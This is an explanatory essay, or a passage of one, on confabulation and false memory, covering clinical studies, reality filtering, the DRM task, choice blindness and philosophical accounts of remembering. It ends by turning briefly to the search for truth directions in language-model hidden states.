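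In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) extended the test to four forms in 29 patients with amnesia. They counted intrusions as before and measured momentary confabulations with a questionnaire. They classed ten patients as "behaviourally spontaneous" confabulators, meaning they acted on their confabulations and were confused about the time, the place or their situation. Five of the ten kept trying to leave the hospital to go to work. One man, a fantastic confabulator, said that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him because he was a spy.

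| Form | How the researchers identified it | What it went with |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | False words in recall of a list | None of the abilities tested |
| Momentary | False answers to a questionnaire | Slow switching between tasks, answering questions about invented things, and one of two reality-filtering measures |
| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acting on confabulations, with disorientation | Failure on both reality-filtering tasks |
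| Fantastic | Implausible stories | Failure on most tests of memory and thinking |

Intrusions, which are false words produced in a memory test, were clearly separate from the other forms of confabulation. The fantastic confabulator gave 21 false answers to the questionnaire, more than anyone else, but produced only one intrusion. The term "provoked confabulation" can mean either an intrusion or a false answer to a question, but the two don't vary together, so a test for one is of little help in predicting the other.

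Momentary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation are less clearly separate. Patients who act on their false beliefs also talk about them, so Nahum and colleagues treat the behaviourally spontaneous form as a subtype of the momentary one, with its own cause. Patients with this subtype gave an average of 10 false answers to the questionnaire, compared with 5 for the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out questions about time and place.

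Only one patient had the fantastic form. The researchers also examined about twenty measures in a small group, so some of the weaker associations could be due to chance. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2020 review, reports no consensus on the causes, types or even the definition of confabulation. The separation between intrusions and acting on false beliefs is more secure because it appeared in both studies, although Schnider took part in both.

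### Filling gaps in memory

Bonhoeffer's explanation was still current in 1994, when the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described confabulation as inventing events to fill gaps in memory. But patients need not be filling these gaps out of embarrassment. Arnold Pick suggested in 1921 that the brain might fill them automatically, as it fills in the blind spot of the eye.

Schnider and colleagues tested for a tendency to fill gaps by asking 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Healthy people answered 0.8 of them on average, patients with amnesia who didn't confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, and two of the spontaneous confabulators answered none.

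The result shows that a patient can confabulate spontaneously without a general tendency to fill gaps. It is weak evidence that the groups don't differ, because only five spontaneous confabulators took the test and they averaged four times as high as healthy people.

Nahum and colleagues used similar questions and found some support for gap-filling in momentary confabulation. Patients who answered more of the impossible questions also gave more false answers to the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But both tests count false answers to questions, so the correlation might show only that some patients confabulate whenever someone asks them a question. Only 5 of 25 patients answered any of the impossible questions.

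More evidence comes from Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery, which has 11 sets of 15 questions. Three sets cover particular events in the patient's past, the current time and place, and the patient's plans. Six cover knowledge of facts, including the patient's own biography, the meanings of words, history and the likely future of the world. The other two contain questions that healthy people can't answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975.

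Many patients who confabulate about yesterday still say "I don't know" when asked about things like Mexican politics in 1975. Dalla Barba and La Corte count this as evidence against gap-filling. Nahum and colleagues found so few false answers to such questions that they didn't analyse them separately. Confabulation is therefore not a general inability to admit ignorance. Patients may confabulate about yesterday because the question brings to mind a familiar routine that could pass for an answer, whereas nothing like that comes to mind about Mexican politics.

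*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes one exception, C, a 61-year-old man with severe memory loss caused by alcohol misuse and vitamin deficiency. He gave an unusually high number of false answers to the unanswerable questions about his own past. For example, he said that he had been working as an aircraft technician the previous year, which had been true 30 years earlier. This looks more like an old memory assigned to the wrong time than an answer invented to fill a gap, though the gap may have allowed the mistake.

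### Executive failure and wishful thinking

Many patients who confabulate have damage to the frontal lobes, which are important for executive functions such as planning, switching between tasks and suppressing unsuitable responses. An influential theory therefore holds that confabulation requires both amnesia, which removes the right memory, and executive failure, which prevents the patient from noticing that the replacement is wrong.

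Reasonable evidence supports the theory for momentary confabulation. Nahum and colleagues gave patients the trail-making test, in which people join numbered circles in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for the alternating part accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers to the questionnaire.

Poor executive function is a weaker explanation for patients who act on their confabulations. Studies of mixed groups of patients often found that those with worse executive function confabulated more, but severe brain damage can cause both problems, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. When Schnider and colleagues compared patients with similarly severe amnesia, spontaneous confabulators did no worse on executive tests than the others. Poor executive function didn't explain provoked errors either, since patients with more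 intrusions recalled more of the right words and were better at listing words quickly. Schnider and colleagues suggest that searching a poor memory hard produces intrusions along with correct words.

In the 2012 results, the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators did worse than the others on the trail-making test, but their scores did not improve a prediction based on reality filtering and delayed recall. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that executive failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation.

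According to another theory, patients believe what they would like to be true. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues found that confabulations often present a patient's situation as better than it is. A patient's belief that they are a working psychiatrist would fit this pattern. But some confabulations are bleak. One man in the 2012 study thought he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both regularly visited him in hospital.

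Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material affects reality filtering, the process that Schnider thinks is faulty in these patients. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 healthy people during a version of Schnider's recognition task with pleasant and neutral pictures. The signal that Schnider links to reality filtering was equally strong for both kinds of picture. This counts against the idea that pleasant memories escape the filter more easily, at least in healthy people. It doesn't rule out that wishes influence what patients confabulate about, and Schnider accepts that motives may help determine this once the filter has failed.

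### Failing to check what comes to mind

Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues locate the fault in retrieval. They distinguish two ways of remembering. Sometimes a cue brings a memory to mind automatically, as a song might bring back a particular summer. At other times people have to search, and then check whether what they have found fits the question. The researchers call this second process strategic retrieval. Without it, a patient accepts the first idea that comes to mind as a true memory. (Their account also includes an immediate feeling of rightness, which precedes deliberate checking.)

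If the fault is in searching and checking memory, it should also affect memories unrelated to the patient's life. In a 1997 study, Moscovitch and Melo asked patients to recall personal experiences and historical events related to particular words, and those who confabulated gave more wrong details about both. Gilboa and colleagues later found that confabulating patients made more mistakes when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories. A theory limited to autobiographical memory would not easily explain these errors.

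However, Nahum and colleagues point out that some patients who are severely confused about their present situation make no errors about general knowledge. Faulty strategic retrieval may therefore explain confabulation in only some patients, or patients may need strategic retrieval less for well-learned facts.

Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed a narrower check, in which people decide where a memory came from, for example whether they experienced an event or only imagined it. They suggested that confabulating patients fail at this check. But when Johnson tested the idea, a confabulating patient did no worse at identifying the sources of memories than patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate. Poor source memory may therefore accompany confabulation, but it can't be the whole cause.

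Schnider's broader complaint is that most of these theories are only about why patients tell false stories. The psychiatrist also acted on hers when she left the room to see her patients. A theory of her case has to explain why an old memory seemed to her to describe the present.

### The repeated-recognition task

Schnider's task measures whether people can tell memories that concern the present from memories that don't. In the original version, a person sees a series of 120 drawings, each for two seconds. Eight drawings appear six times each, and 72 appear once. For each one, the person says whether it has already appeared in the series. The right answer is "yes" for the 40 repetitions and "no" for the 80 first appearances.

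Patients can answer correctly in this first run from familiarity alone. If a drawing of a key looks familiar, it must have appeared earlier in the series, so the answer is "yes"; otherwise it is "no". A patient who could store no new information would fail this run.

About an hour later, the person sees the same drawings in a different order and has to identify only repetitions within this second run. Now the key looks familiar the first time it appears, because it was in the first run, but the right answer is "no". Since every drawing looks familiar, the person has to sense whether the familiarity comes from the current run or the previous one. The person doesn't have to say when a picture appeared or put events in order, which patients with amnesia often can't do even if they never confabulate.

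The score compares false alarms in the two runs. A false alarm is a "yes" to a drawing that hasn't yet appeared in that run, and a hit is a "yes" to a real repetition. If $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $H$ is the number of hits, then

$$\text{TCC} = \frac{FP_2}{H_2} - \frac{FP_1}{H_1}$$

If a patient has 30 hits in each run, with 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second, the temporal context confusion (TCC) score is 18/30 − 3/30, or 0.5. Dividing by hits adjusts for patients who recognise few pictures or tend to answer "yes", and subtracting the first run removes errors that the patient would have made anyway.

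In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took both runs scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The other patients with amnesia did about as well as healthy people. Scores were unrelated to intrusions. In the 2012 study, behaviourally spontaneous confabulators averaged 0.52 and the others averaged 0.18.

Schnider and colleagues at first concluded that spontaneous confabulators couldn't recognise the temporal order of their memories. But two different faults could produce the same test score. Patients might store new information too weakly for it to compete with old memories, or they might fail to suppress old memories that had become active. The researchers used four runs in a later experiment to separate these faults. Weak storage should have reduced hits within each run, while a failure to suppress should have increased false alarms from run to run.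 False alarms rose sharply in patients who confused reality, but not in other patients with amnesia.

Schnider calls the missing process reality filtering. Its proposed role is only to signal that an active memory does not concern the present. Without that signal, the person treats the memory as current. The psychiatrist's memory of her working life was accurate, but on this account she lacked the signal that should have marked it as past.

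Schnider and colleagues also followed eight patients over five years, and only those who stopped confabulating returned to normal on the second run of the task. No other measure of memory or executive function tracked their recovery as closely. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups because each patient served as their own control, but it doesn't establish which change caused the other.

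A different task produced similar results in 2012. Patients repeatedly saw the same two faces and predicted which one would have a black disc on its nose. After several correct predictions, the disc didn't appear on the expected face because it had moved to the other one, and the patient should then have switched to that face. Behaviourally spontaneous confabulators stayed with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. They seem to have had trouble learning from an expected event that didn't happen, which would help explain why the psychiatrist wasn't put off by the absence of her patients. The deficit wasn't entirely specific to this kind of learning, since these confabulators also made somewhat more errors in following the original rule.

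A rule combining performance on this task with delayed recall of a word list correctly classified all ten behaviourally spontaneous confabulators and 89% of the other patients. The researchers fitted the rule to the same patients they classified, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones. Delayed recall contributed to the classification, which shows that the severity of amnesia still mattered to some extent.

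### Where the damage lies and when the signal appears

Schnider overlaid brain scans of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months. The damage overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the back of the underside of the frontal lobes. When healthy people did repeated runs of the recognition task, activity peaked in the same region. Monkeys with damage to the corresponding area had more difficulty abandoning a choice that no longer brought a reward.

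Together these findings are more persuasive than the overlap alone. An aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, one of the most common causes of this kind of confabulation, tends to damage this region, so these patients' scans would overlap there to some extent whatever caused their symptoms. Schnider acknowledges that only a minority of people with this damage suffer lasting confusion about reality, so a lesion there is not enough to predict confabulation. He also acknowledges that nearly all who do suffer it eventually recover.

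Electrical recordings indicate when the filter might act. In healthy people, most pictures in the task produced a negative signal over the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared. The exceptions were pictures appearing for the first time within the second run, which confabulating patients wrongly accept as repetitions. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures didn't differ until about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts memories by whether they concern the present before the person consciously recognises their content. If so, conscious reflection comes too late to replace the filter, and patients have no reason to doubt the result.

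Schnider's team also tried to disturb the process in healthy people. On a very difficult version of the task, participants made more false alarms after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. The experiment supports the idea that the process depends on dopamine, though it did not come close to making healthy people confabulate.

Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within 300 milliseconds. But Schnider claims only that the filter registers whether a memory concerns the present, not that it verifies the memory's content. Their other objection, that the runs are at most about an hour apart while patients confuse the present with events from years or decades ago, is harder to answer. The task might measure a related weakness that often occurs in the same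 patients.

The task also has practical limits. A patient who remembers nothing from the first run cannot confuse it with the second. One patient was so wary of the second run that he answered "no" to every picture. His confusion appeared only when he repeated the task after learning that correctly recognised repetitions would count too. The task predicted confabulation poorly in some studies of patients who had the same disease but differed in the severity of their memory loss. It was never meant to predict momentary confabulations or intrusions in general.

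### Mistaking habits for events

Dalla Barba and La Corte offer a different explanation, based on two kinds of consciousness. *Temporal consciousness* lets people remember their own past, such as a particular dinner last Tuesday, locate themselves in the present and imagine their own future. *Knowing consciousness* gives access to facts, such as that France is a republic. In their view, patients with the deepest amnesia have lost temporal consciousness, while patients who confabulate still have it but experience habits and repeated events as single events.

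This fits what many patients say. When asked what they did yesterday, people who have been in hospital for weeks often reply that they went to work or had dinner at home. Serra and colleagues tested the idea with a recognition task in which some items appeared once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that the repeated items had appeared only once, but other patients with amnesia didn't. The theory also accounts for errors about the future, since a patient who expects to go to work tomorrow is making the same mistake as one who claims to have gone yesterday.

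The clearest support comes from *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011), which describes TA, a patient who developed lasting amnesia and confabulation after an aneurysm burst. TA confabulated about the personal past, the current time and place, and the personal future, but not about impersonal knowledge, even when the questions concerned the future of the world. So neither a general tendency to make things up nor a general difficulty with thinking about the future can explain the pattern.

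La Corte and colleagues argue that temporal consciousness explains TA's case best. Reality filtering could also explain much of it, because a patient who mistakes old memories for current ones would be wrong about the present and about plans but could still know general facts. The case is therefore harder to explain with theories in which impaired checking affects every kind of memory.

Not all patients show TA's pattern. Kopelman and colleagues had earlier studied a woman, AB, who confabulated about general knowledge as well as her own life, though her cancer may have contributed. In *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (2020), Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues gave the Confabulation Battery to two people with Alzheimer's disease. One gave five false answers, three about personal events and two about general knowledge, and only two of the five were habits. The other answered all 165 questions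 correctly but kept telling people that his sister was stealing from his house. The battery can evidently miss spontaneous confabulation, though false beliefs like his are hard to distinguish from delusions.

### The dispute over the hippocampus

The two theories disagree most directly about the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that is needed to form new memories of events. Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that it places memories in a person's past, present or future. When other parts of the brain are damaged, it can receive distorted information, which it then presents as a personal memory. In this sense, they regard the hippocampus as the source of confabulations.

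Dalla Barba and La Corte's main evidence is anatomical. Confabulation has accompanied damage to more than 20 brain areas in different patients, so they doubt that any one of those areas can be responsible. Confabulating patients all seem to have a hippocampus that still works at least in part. Gilboa and Moscovitch reviewed 79 cases and found no hippocampal damage in any of them. Patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides have profound amnesia, but Dalla Barba and La Corte report that these patients don't confabulate and instead answer "I don't know" when asked about last night's dinner.

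Schnider rejects this claim, arguing that patients can confabulate even with extensive hippocampal damage. One of Schnider's examples is the lawyer with limbic encephalitis. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation was severe in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right, so part of the structure could still have been working. TA's case doesn't settle the matter either, because the scans showed damage only to the right hippocampus.

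Dalla Barba and La Corte claim that confabulation requires a partly working hippocampus. They acknowledge that a well-documented patient who confabulated after complete destruction of both hippocampi would refute their theory. Until someone finds such a patient, the claim remains plausible. But even if it is true, it wouldn't show that the hippocampus is the source of the error. People may need the hippocampus simply to bring a past experience to mind before they can mistake it for the present, and that could fit Schnider's theory equally well.

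## Why false memories and invented reasons feel true

Relatives often fail when they try to correct a confabulating patient. The patient may explain the contradiction away with another confabulation, according to Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Patients tell their false stories with conviction, so some clinicians call confabulation "honest lying", a phrase quoted in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

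If Schnider is right about reality filtering, these patients get no signal that anything is wrong. People with healthy brains also remember words they never heard and explain choices they never made, and they don't notice a problem either. Feeling sure of something false is therefore not in itself a sign of brain damage.

### The feeling of rightness

Gilboa, Moscovitch and their colleagues use the term "feeling of rightness" for the immediate sense that a retrieved memory is correct. People asked for their mother's first name have this feeling and accept the answer at once, but when asked what they had for lunch three weeks ago, they doubt the first idea that comes to mind and keep searching. If this feeling determines whether people deliberately check a memory, a patient who feels sure of a wrong one may never check it, even if still able to.

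Triviño and colleagues write that confabulating patients have a strong feeling of rightness, while Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, reports Gilboa's view that they have lost it. Both can be true if the feeling no longer tracks accuracy, so that wrong memories feel as right as correct ones. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest that patients process too much irrelevant information, which inflates the feeling. For example, a patient trying to remember last night's dinner in hospital might picture the kitchen at home in great detail and take the detail as evidence that they ate there.

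Vivid detail can mislead healthy people too. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a study in which researchers led people to believe they had lived through emotional events, such as a hospital stay. These false memories were nearly indistinguishable from the memories of people who had really experienced such events.

Several researchers link the feeling of rightness to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is often damaged in confabulating patients. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, healthy people who more often mistook imagined items for ones they had seen had less activity in part of this region. This is a correlation, and the researchers consider the region's exact role unclear.

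Many patients are also unaware that their memory is impaired. Neurologists call such unawareness of a deficit anosognosia. It differs from a false feeling of rightness about a particular memory, because someone who knows their memory is poor can still feel certain about a false memory of yesterday's dinner. But a patient with both problems has no general reason to distrust a memory that feels right.

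### Teaching patients to doubt

Triviño and colleagues tested whether patients could learn to doubt their memories. They recruited 20 people at a hospital in Granada who had been confabulating for at least three months without improvement. All 20 acted on their confabulations, for instance by trying to leave for work, and all found strangers' faces familiar. A neuropsychologist assigned them in sequence, ten to treatment and ten to a waiting list.

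The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or sentences about daily life, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original material again, so the patient could not dispute the corrections. She also told the patient to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

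Before and after the three weeks, both groups did three test sessions without feedback, on material that wasn't in the treatment sessions. The averages per patient were as follows.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

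Confabulations fell by 73% in the treated group and rose by 19% in the waiting group. Five patients from the waiting group then had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0. The treated patients left about as many questions unanswered as before, so saying less doesn't alone explain their improvement. According to relatives and therapists, nine of the ten also stopped acting on confabulations.

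The trial has weaknesses that make the size of the effect uncertain. Patients weren't assigned to groups at random, and later in the trial their group depended on whether they lived in the city. The therapist knew which group each patient was in. The researchers analysed the results from the first six patients in each group before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only once they had the final results. The waiting group didn't receive equivalent attention from a therapist. Triviño and colleagues say the effect lasted more than 18 months, but only one patient was tested at that point. Three others, tested after three months, averaged 14.7 confabulations.

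Even so, an improvement this large in three weeks is hard to explain if the injury had destroyed the patients' ability to check their memories. Triviño and colleagues conclude that the ability survived but that patients didn't use it, because no competing memory came to mind to make them doubt the first. A standard word-list test given to 15 treated patients supports this. Their recall of the right words didn't improve significantly, but the number of false words fell from 11.8 to 5.4. If the treatment had only helped them learn, they should have recalled more of the right words.

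The patients also became more aware of their memory problems and expressed little certainty about the few confabulations that remained. These are the researchers' impressions, not measurements of confidence. It is unclear whether the treatment changed how the memories felt or taught patients not to trust that feeling.

### Words that nobody said

The best-known way to produce false memories in healthy people is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task. Participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that leaves out the word connecting them, "sleep". Many participants later remember the missing word, which researchers call the critical lure, as having been on the list.

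Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the task in 1995 from work James Deese published in 1959. Students recalled the critical lure 40% of the time in the first experiment, which used 12-word lists, and 55% of the time in the second, which used 15-word lists. In a recognition test in the second experiment, covering lists they had already tried to recall, students said they had heard 81% of the critical lures and 79% of the words on the lists. They said they could remember the moment of hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the words on the lists.

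In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found that the rate of false recall varied widely between them. The most effective list made 65% of participants recall "window". In *Data from "A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep"*, which used shortened lists of eight words, only about 15% did.

*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* reports that warning people to avoid the critical lure makes the false memory less common but doesn't eliminate it, and that people are highly confident in these memories.

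One explanation is that the listed words bring "sleep" to mind during study, and people later mistake having thought of it for having heard it. Another is that people store both the exact words and the general meaning of the list, and fall back on the meaning when they can't retrieve the words. Some psychologists also see the error as a side effect of a useful ability to generalise from experience. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (Warner, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by giving 202 young adults five lists of ten words and several other memory tasks. People who were better at remembering specific details recalled fewer lures. Once the researchers accounted for memory for detail, the ability to generalise had no separate relationship with false recall. The result favours poor memory for detail as the cause, at least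 of why some people recall more lures than others.

These errors feel certain, as confabulations do, but they probably arise differently. Warner and colleagues note that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to have fewer false memories of this kind. Damage to this region is the most closely associated with confabulation, so if it caused a general failure to reject false memories, these people should have more of them. Falsely remembering "sleep" may require an intact ability to connect the related words on the list. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023), a review of studies of people with a history of substance abuse, found a similar difference between kinds of false memory. All but one of the studies of critical lures, which are unstudied words like "sleep", found no significant difference from healthy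 people, whereas most studies of other false memories found more of them in the substance-abuse group.

### What the brain registers

A person might feel no difference between a true memory and a false one even though their brain activity differs. But functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of brain activity, mostly shows similarities between the two. *Evidence of memory from brain data* quotes an earlier review that called this overlap "ubiquitous" when the false item shares the general meaning of what people studied.

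Some of this shared activity seems to depend on what the person believes. In *The parietal memory network activates similarly* (2017), researchers scanned people during a DRM recognition test. A set of parietal regions responded about equally to words that participants correctly called old and lures that they wrongly called old, but less to lures that they correctly rejected. All the lures were new, so the difference depended on whether they felt old to the participants.

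The most widely discussed difference is that true memories produce more activity in sensory areas than false ones, perhaps because people are recovering traces of what they saw or heard. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes the support for this as mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Scott Slotnick and Daniel Schacter, participants studied abstract shapes and later judged whether shapes were old or new. Early visual areas were more active when participants correctly called a studied shape old than when they wrongly called a similar new shape old. Later visual areas were active in both cases. Slotnick and Schacter attributed the difference in early visual areas to priming, an automatic effect of having seen something before, and suggested that it may not be accessible to consciousness.

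Even if that is right, the signal indicates that a person has seen a shape before, not that the memory is true. Someone who saw the shape last week and wrongly remembers seeing it today should also show priming. The psychiatrist who went to see patients she no longer had was recalling work she had really done, so she might have had a signal of this kind too.

Results for the hippocampus are inconsistent. A meta-analysis, *Event-related fMRI studies of false memory* (2016), found frontal and parietal areas that were repeatedly active when people retrieved false memories, but no common area in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. Averages may hide large differences between people. In *The Anterior Prefrontal Cortex and the Hippocampus Are Negatively Correlated*, people's hippocampal responses during false memories ranged from a decrease of 0.27% to an increase of 1.43%.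 People with a stronger hippocampal response tended to have a weaker response at the front of the left frontal lobe.

Electrodes inside the brain measure its activity more directly and can show what happens before a person speaks. In *Hippocampal activity predicts contextual misattribution of false memories*, Herz, Bukala and colleagues (2023) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for treatment. After seeing each list of 12 or 15 words, the patients did arithmetic for 20 seconds and then had 30 seconds to say the words from that list. In the main experiment, which used unrelated words, 101 patients had electrodes in the hippocampus.

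Before a false recall, fast activity there (44 to 100 cycles per second) was weaker than before a correct one. Across this and a second experiment, the difference appeared about 650 milliseconds before the person spoke and ended as they began speaking. Slower activity (6 to 18 cycles per second) normally drops before a correct recall. Before a false recall, it dropped about as much if the word had appeared on an earlier list, but less if the word had never appeared in the experiment. A second method of analysis found a small difference between correct words and those from earlier lists, but the slower activity seems mainly to reflect how well a memory matches the situation the person is trying to recall.

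These are averages over thousands of recalls and are of little use for judging a single one. Herz and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings from the whole brain just before each word. For unrelated words, the classifiers identified correct recalls with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, words from earlier lists with 0.53, and words that had never appeared with 0.54. In the second experiment, whose lists contained groups of related words such as flowers and insects, the AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, and the lowest was not statistically different from chance. Classification was significantly better than chance for about 21% of participants in the main experiment and 32% in the second.

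The study also doesn't show that participants failed to feel these differences, because nobody asked them how sure they were. People tend to be less confident in words they recall later in a sequence, so Herz and colleagues used a word's position as a substitute for confidence. The hippocampal differences between correct and false recalls in the main experiment remained when they controlled for position, but position is a crude measure of confidence. A better test would compare true and false memories that people rated equally certain.

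### Reasons for choices people didn't make

People can also be wrong about why they did something. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, shoppers chose them 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the time. Shoppers said they chose based on the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost all of them said no.

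Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they infer a plausible reason much as an outsider would. On this view, an explanation may still be correct if the plausible reason happens to be the real one. The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it doesn't show that position decided any particular shopper's choice, so many of the shoppers who denied its influence may have been right.

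Studies of split-brain patients avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what the speaking half of the brain has seen. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken claw on the right of the visual field and a snowy scene on the left. The claw reached only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, and the snowy scene reached only the right hemisphere. When P.S. picked matching pictures, the right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, P.S. said the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

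The left hemisphere could see the shovel but had no information about the snow. P.S. still gave a reason instead of saying "I don't know". Gazzaniga calls the process that produces these explanations the interpreter, and thinks healthy people have one too, but evidence from a few patients with severe epilepsy and divided brains isn't enough by itself to establish that healthy people do.

In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 healthy participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked participants to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions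 they mentioned afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Participants who missed a swap often explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that the face they had really picked didn't have. Those details can't have been their original reasons, so the researchers knew that these particular explanations were false.

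Johansson and colleagues compared the explanations people gave for their real choices with those they gave for choices that had been swapped. If people normally remember their reasons and make them up only after a swap, the invented reasons might be vaguer or more hesitant. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations were. In 2006, the team used word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to compare the wording, and found very few differences.

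This might mean that people also construct many of their explanations for real choices afterwards. But the comparison covers only what people said, and a memory of the real reason could produce the same sentence as an invention based on the photograph. The measures could also have missed subtle differences. Attractiveness may be a special case, because people may choose quickly, without a clear reason that they could later remember. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later got similar results with jam and tea, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

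### Whether confabulating and remembering are one process

Suppose a hospital patient says every day that he had dinner at home the night before. One evening his family takes him home for dinner, and he forgets it completely. The next day he makes his usual claim, and this time it is true. Most people would hesitate to say that he remembers the dinner, because he would have said the same thing if he had eaten on the ward. Philosophers call this veridical confabulation, and they disagree about what makes it different from remembering.

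According to causal theories, a person remembers an event only if experiencing it helped produce the later memory in the right way, usually through a stored trace. The patient's answer doesn't come from a trace of last night's dinner, so it isn't a memory. Sven Bernecker argued in 2017 that this missing causal history defines confabulation. Unlike a genuine memory, a confabulation would have been the same even if the past had been different.

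Sarah Robins classifies apparent memories by whether the person has retained information from the event and whether the memory is accurate. Successful remembering meets both conditions and confabulation meets neither. Robins uses "misremembering" for cases in which a person retains information but gets something wrong. People who recall "sleep" are misremembering, because they have retained enough of the list to produce a word that fits it.

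Michaelian objects that this doesn't account for the patient who is right by luck. Robins suggests that an accurate memory without retained information is a case of relearning, as when someone forgets a holiday, reads about it in a diary and believes they remember it. But the patient didn't learn about the dinner from anyone. Bernecker's version can distinguish the two cases. If the holiday had been different, an accurate diary and the reader's belief would have been different too, but the patient's answer doesn't depend on the dinner.

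Michaelian defends a rival view, the simulation theory, on which remembering is a way of imagining the past. The mind uses information from many experiences to construct a likely version of an event, much as it imagines a future one. It may use a trace of the event itself, but it doesn't have to. The person remembers successfully if the result is accurate and the system that produced it is reliable, meaning it tends to produce accurate results under normal conditions. The person confabulates when the system has become unreliable, whether or not the result is true.

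One of Michaelian's examples is SD, a patient of Dalla Barba's with a severe head injury. SD said he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was a piece of meat placed on his right knee. He had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race, so real memories contributed to the story. Michaelian argues that the story is confabulation because combining memories in this way is unlikely to produce an accurate account of the previous day.

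| Case | Causal theories | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate memory based on a stored trace, from a healthy system | Remembering | Remembering |
| An accurate reconstruction with no trace of the event, from a healthy system | Not remembering | Remembering |
| An accurate answer by luck, with no trace, from a damaged system | Confabulation, according to Bernecker | Confabulation |
| Recalling "sleep" after a list that didn't include it | Misremembering, according to Robins | Misremembering |

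Simulation theorists and causal theorists disagree mainly about whether someone can remember an event without having stored a trace of it. Someone who has cereal every morning could reconstruct yesterday's breakfast correctly without such a trace. Simulation theorists would call that remembering, and causal theorists would call it a good guess. Michaelian replies that having a trace isn't enough for remembering either. A patient with a damaged memory might draw on a trace of talking to his wife yesterday, invent everything else in his account and be right about the invented parts by chance.

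Neither theory implies that a confabulation should feel different from a memory, or even look different in a brain scan as it comes to mind. Causal theorists distinguish the two by where the memory came from, while simulation theorists look at how often the system gets things right. So the weakness of the signals that Herz and colleagues found doesn't favour either theory.

The simulation theory doesn't clearly classify patients who mistake habits for events. Reconstructing yesterday from routine works well for someone whose days are much alike, and it may go wrong only because the person is now in hospital. If life at home counts as the normal conditions, the patient's memory system is reliable and his answers are ordinary misremembering, but if life in hospital counts, the same system is unreliable and the same answers are confabulations. The theory therefore needs a way to decide which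 conditions count as normal.

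## Whether hidden states show that an answer is false

Electrodes sample only a small part of a human brain, and classifiers trained on their recordings could barely tell false recalls from correct ones. Researchers can record every hidden state of a language model exactly, and many have searched these states for a truth direction, meaning a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

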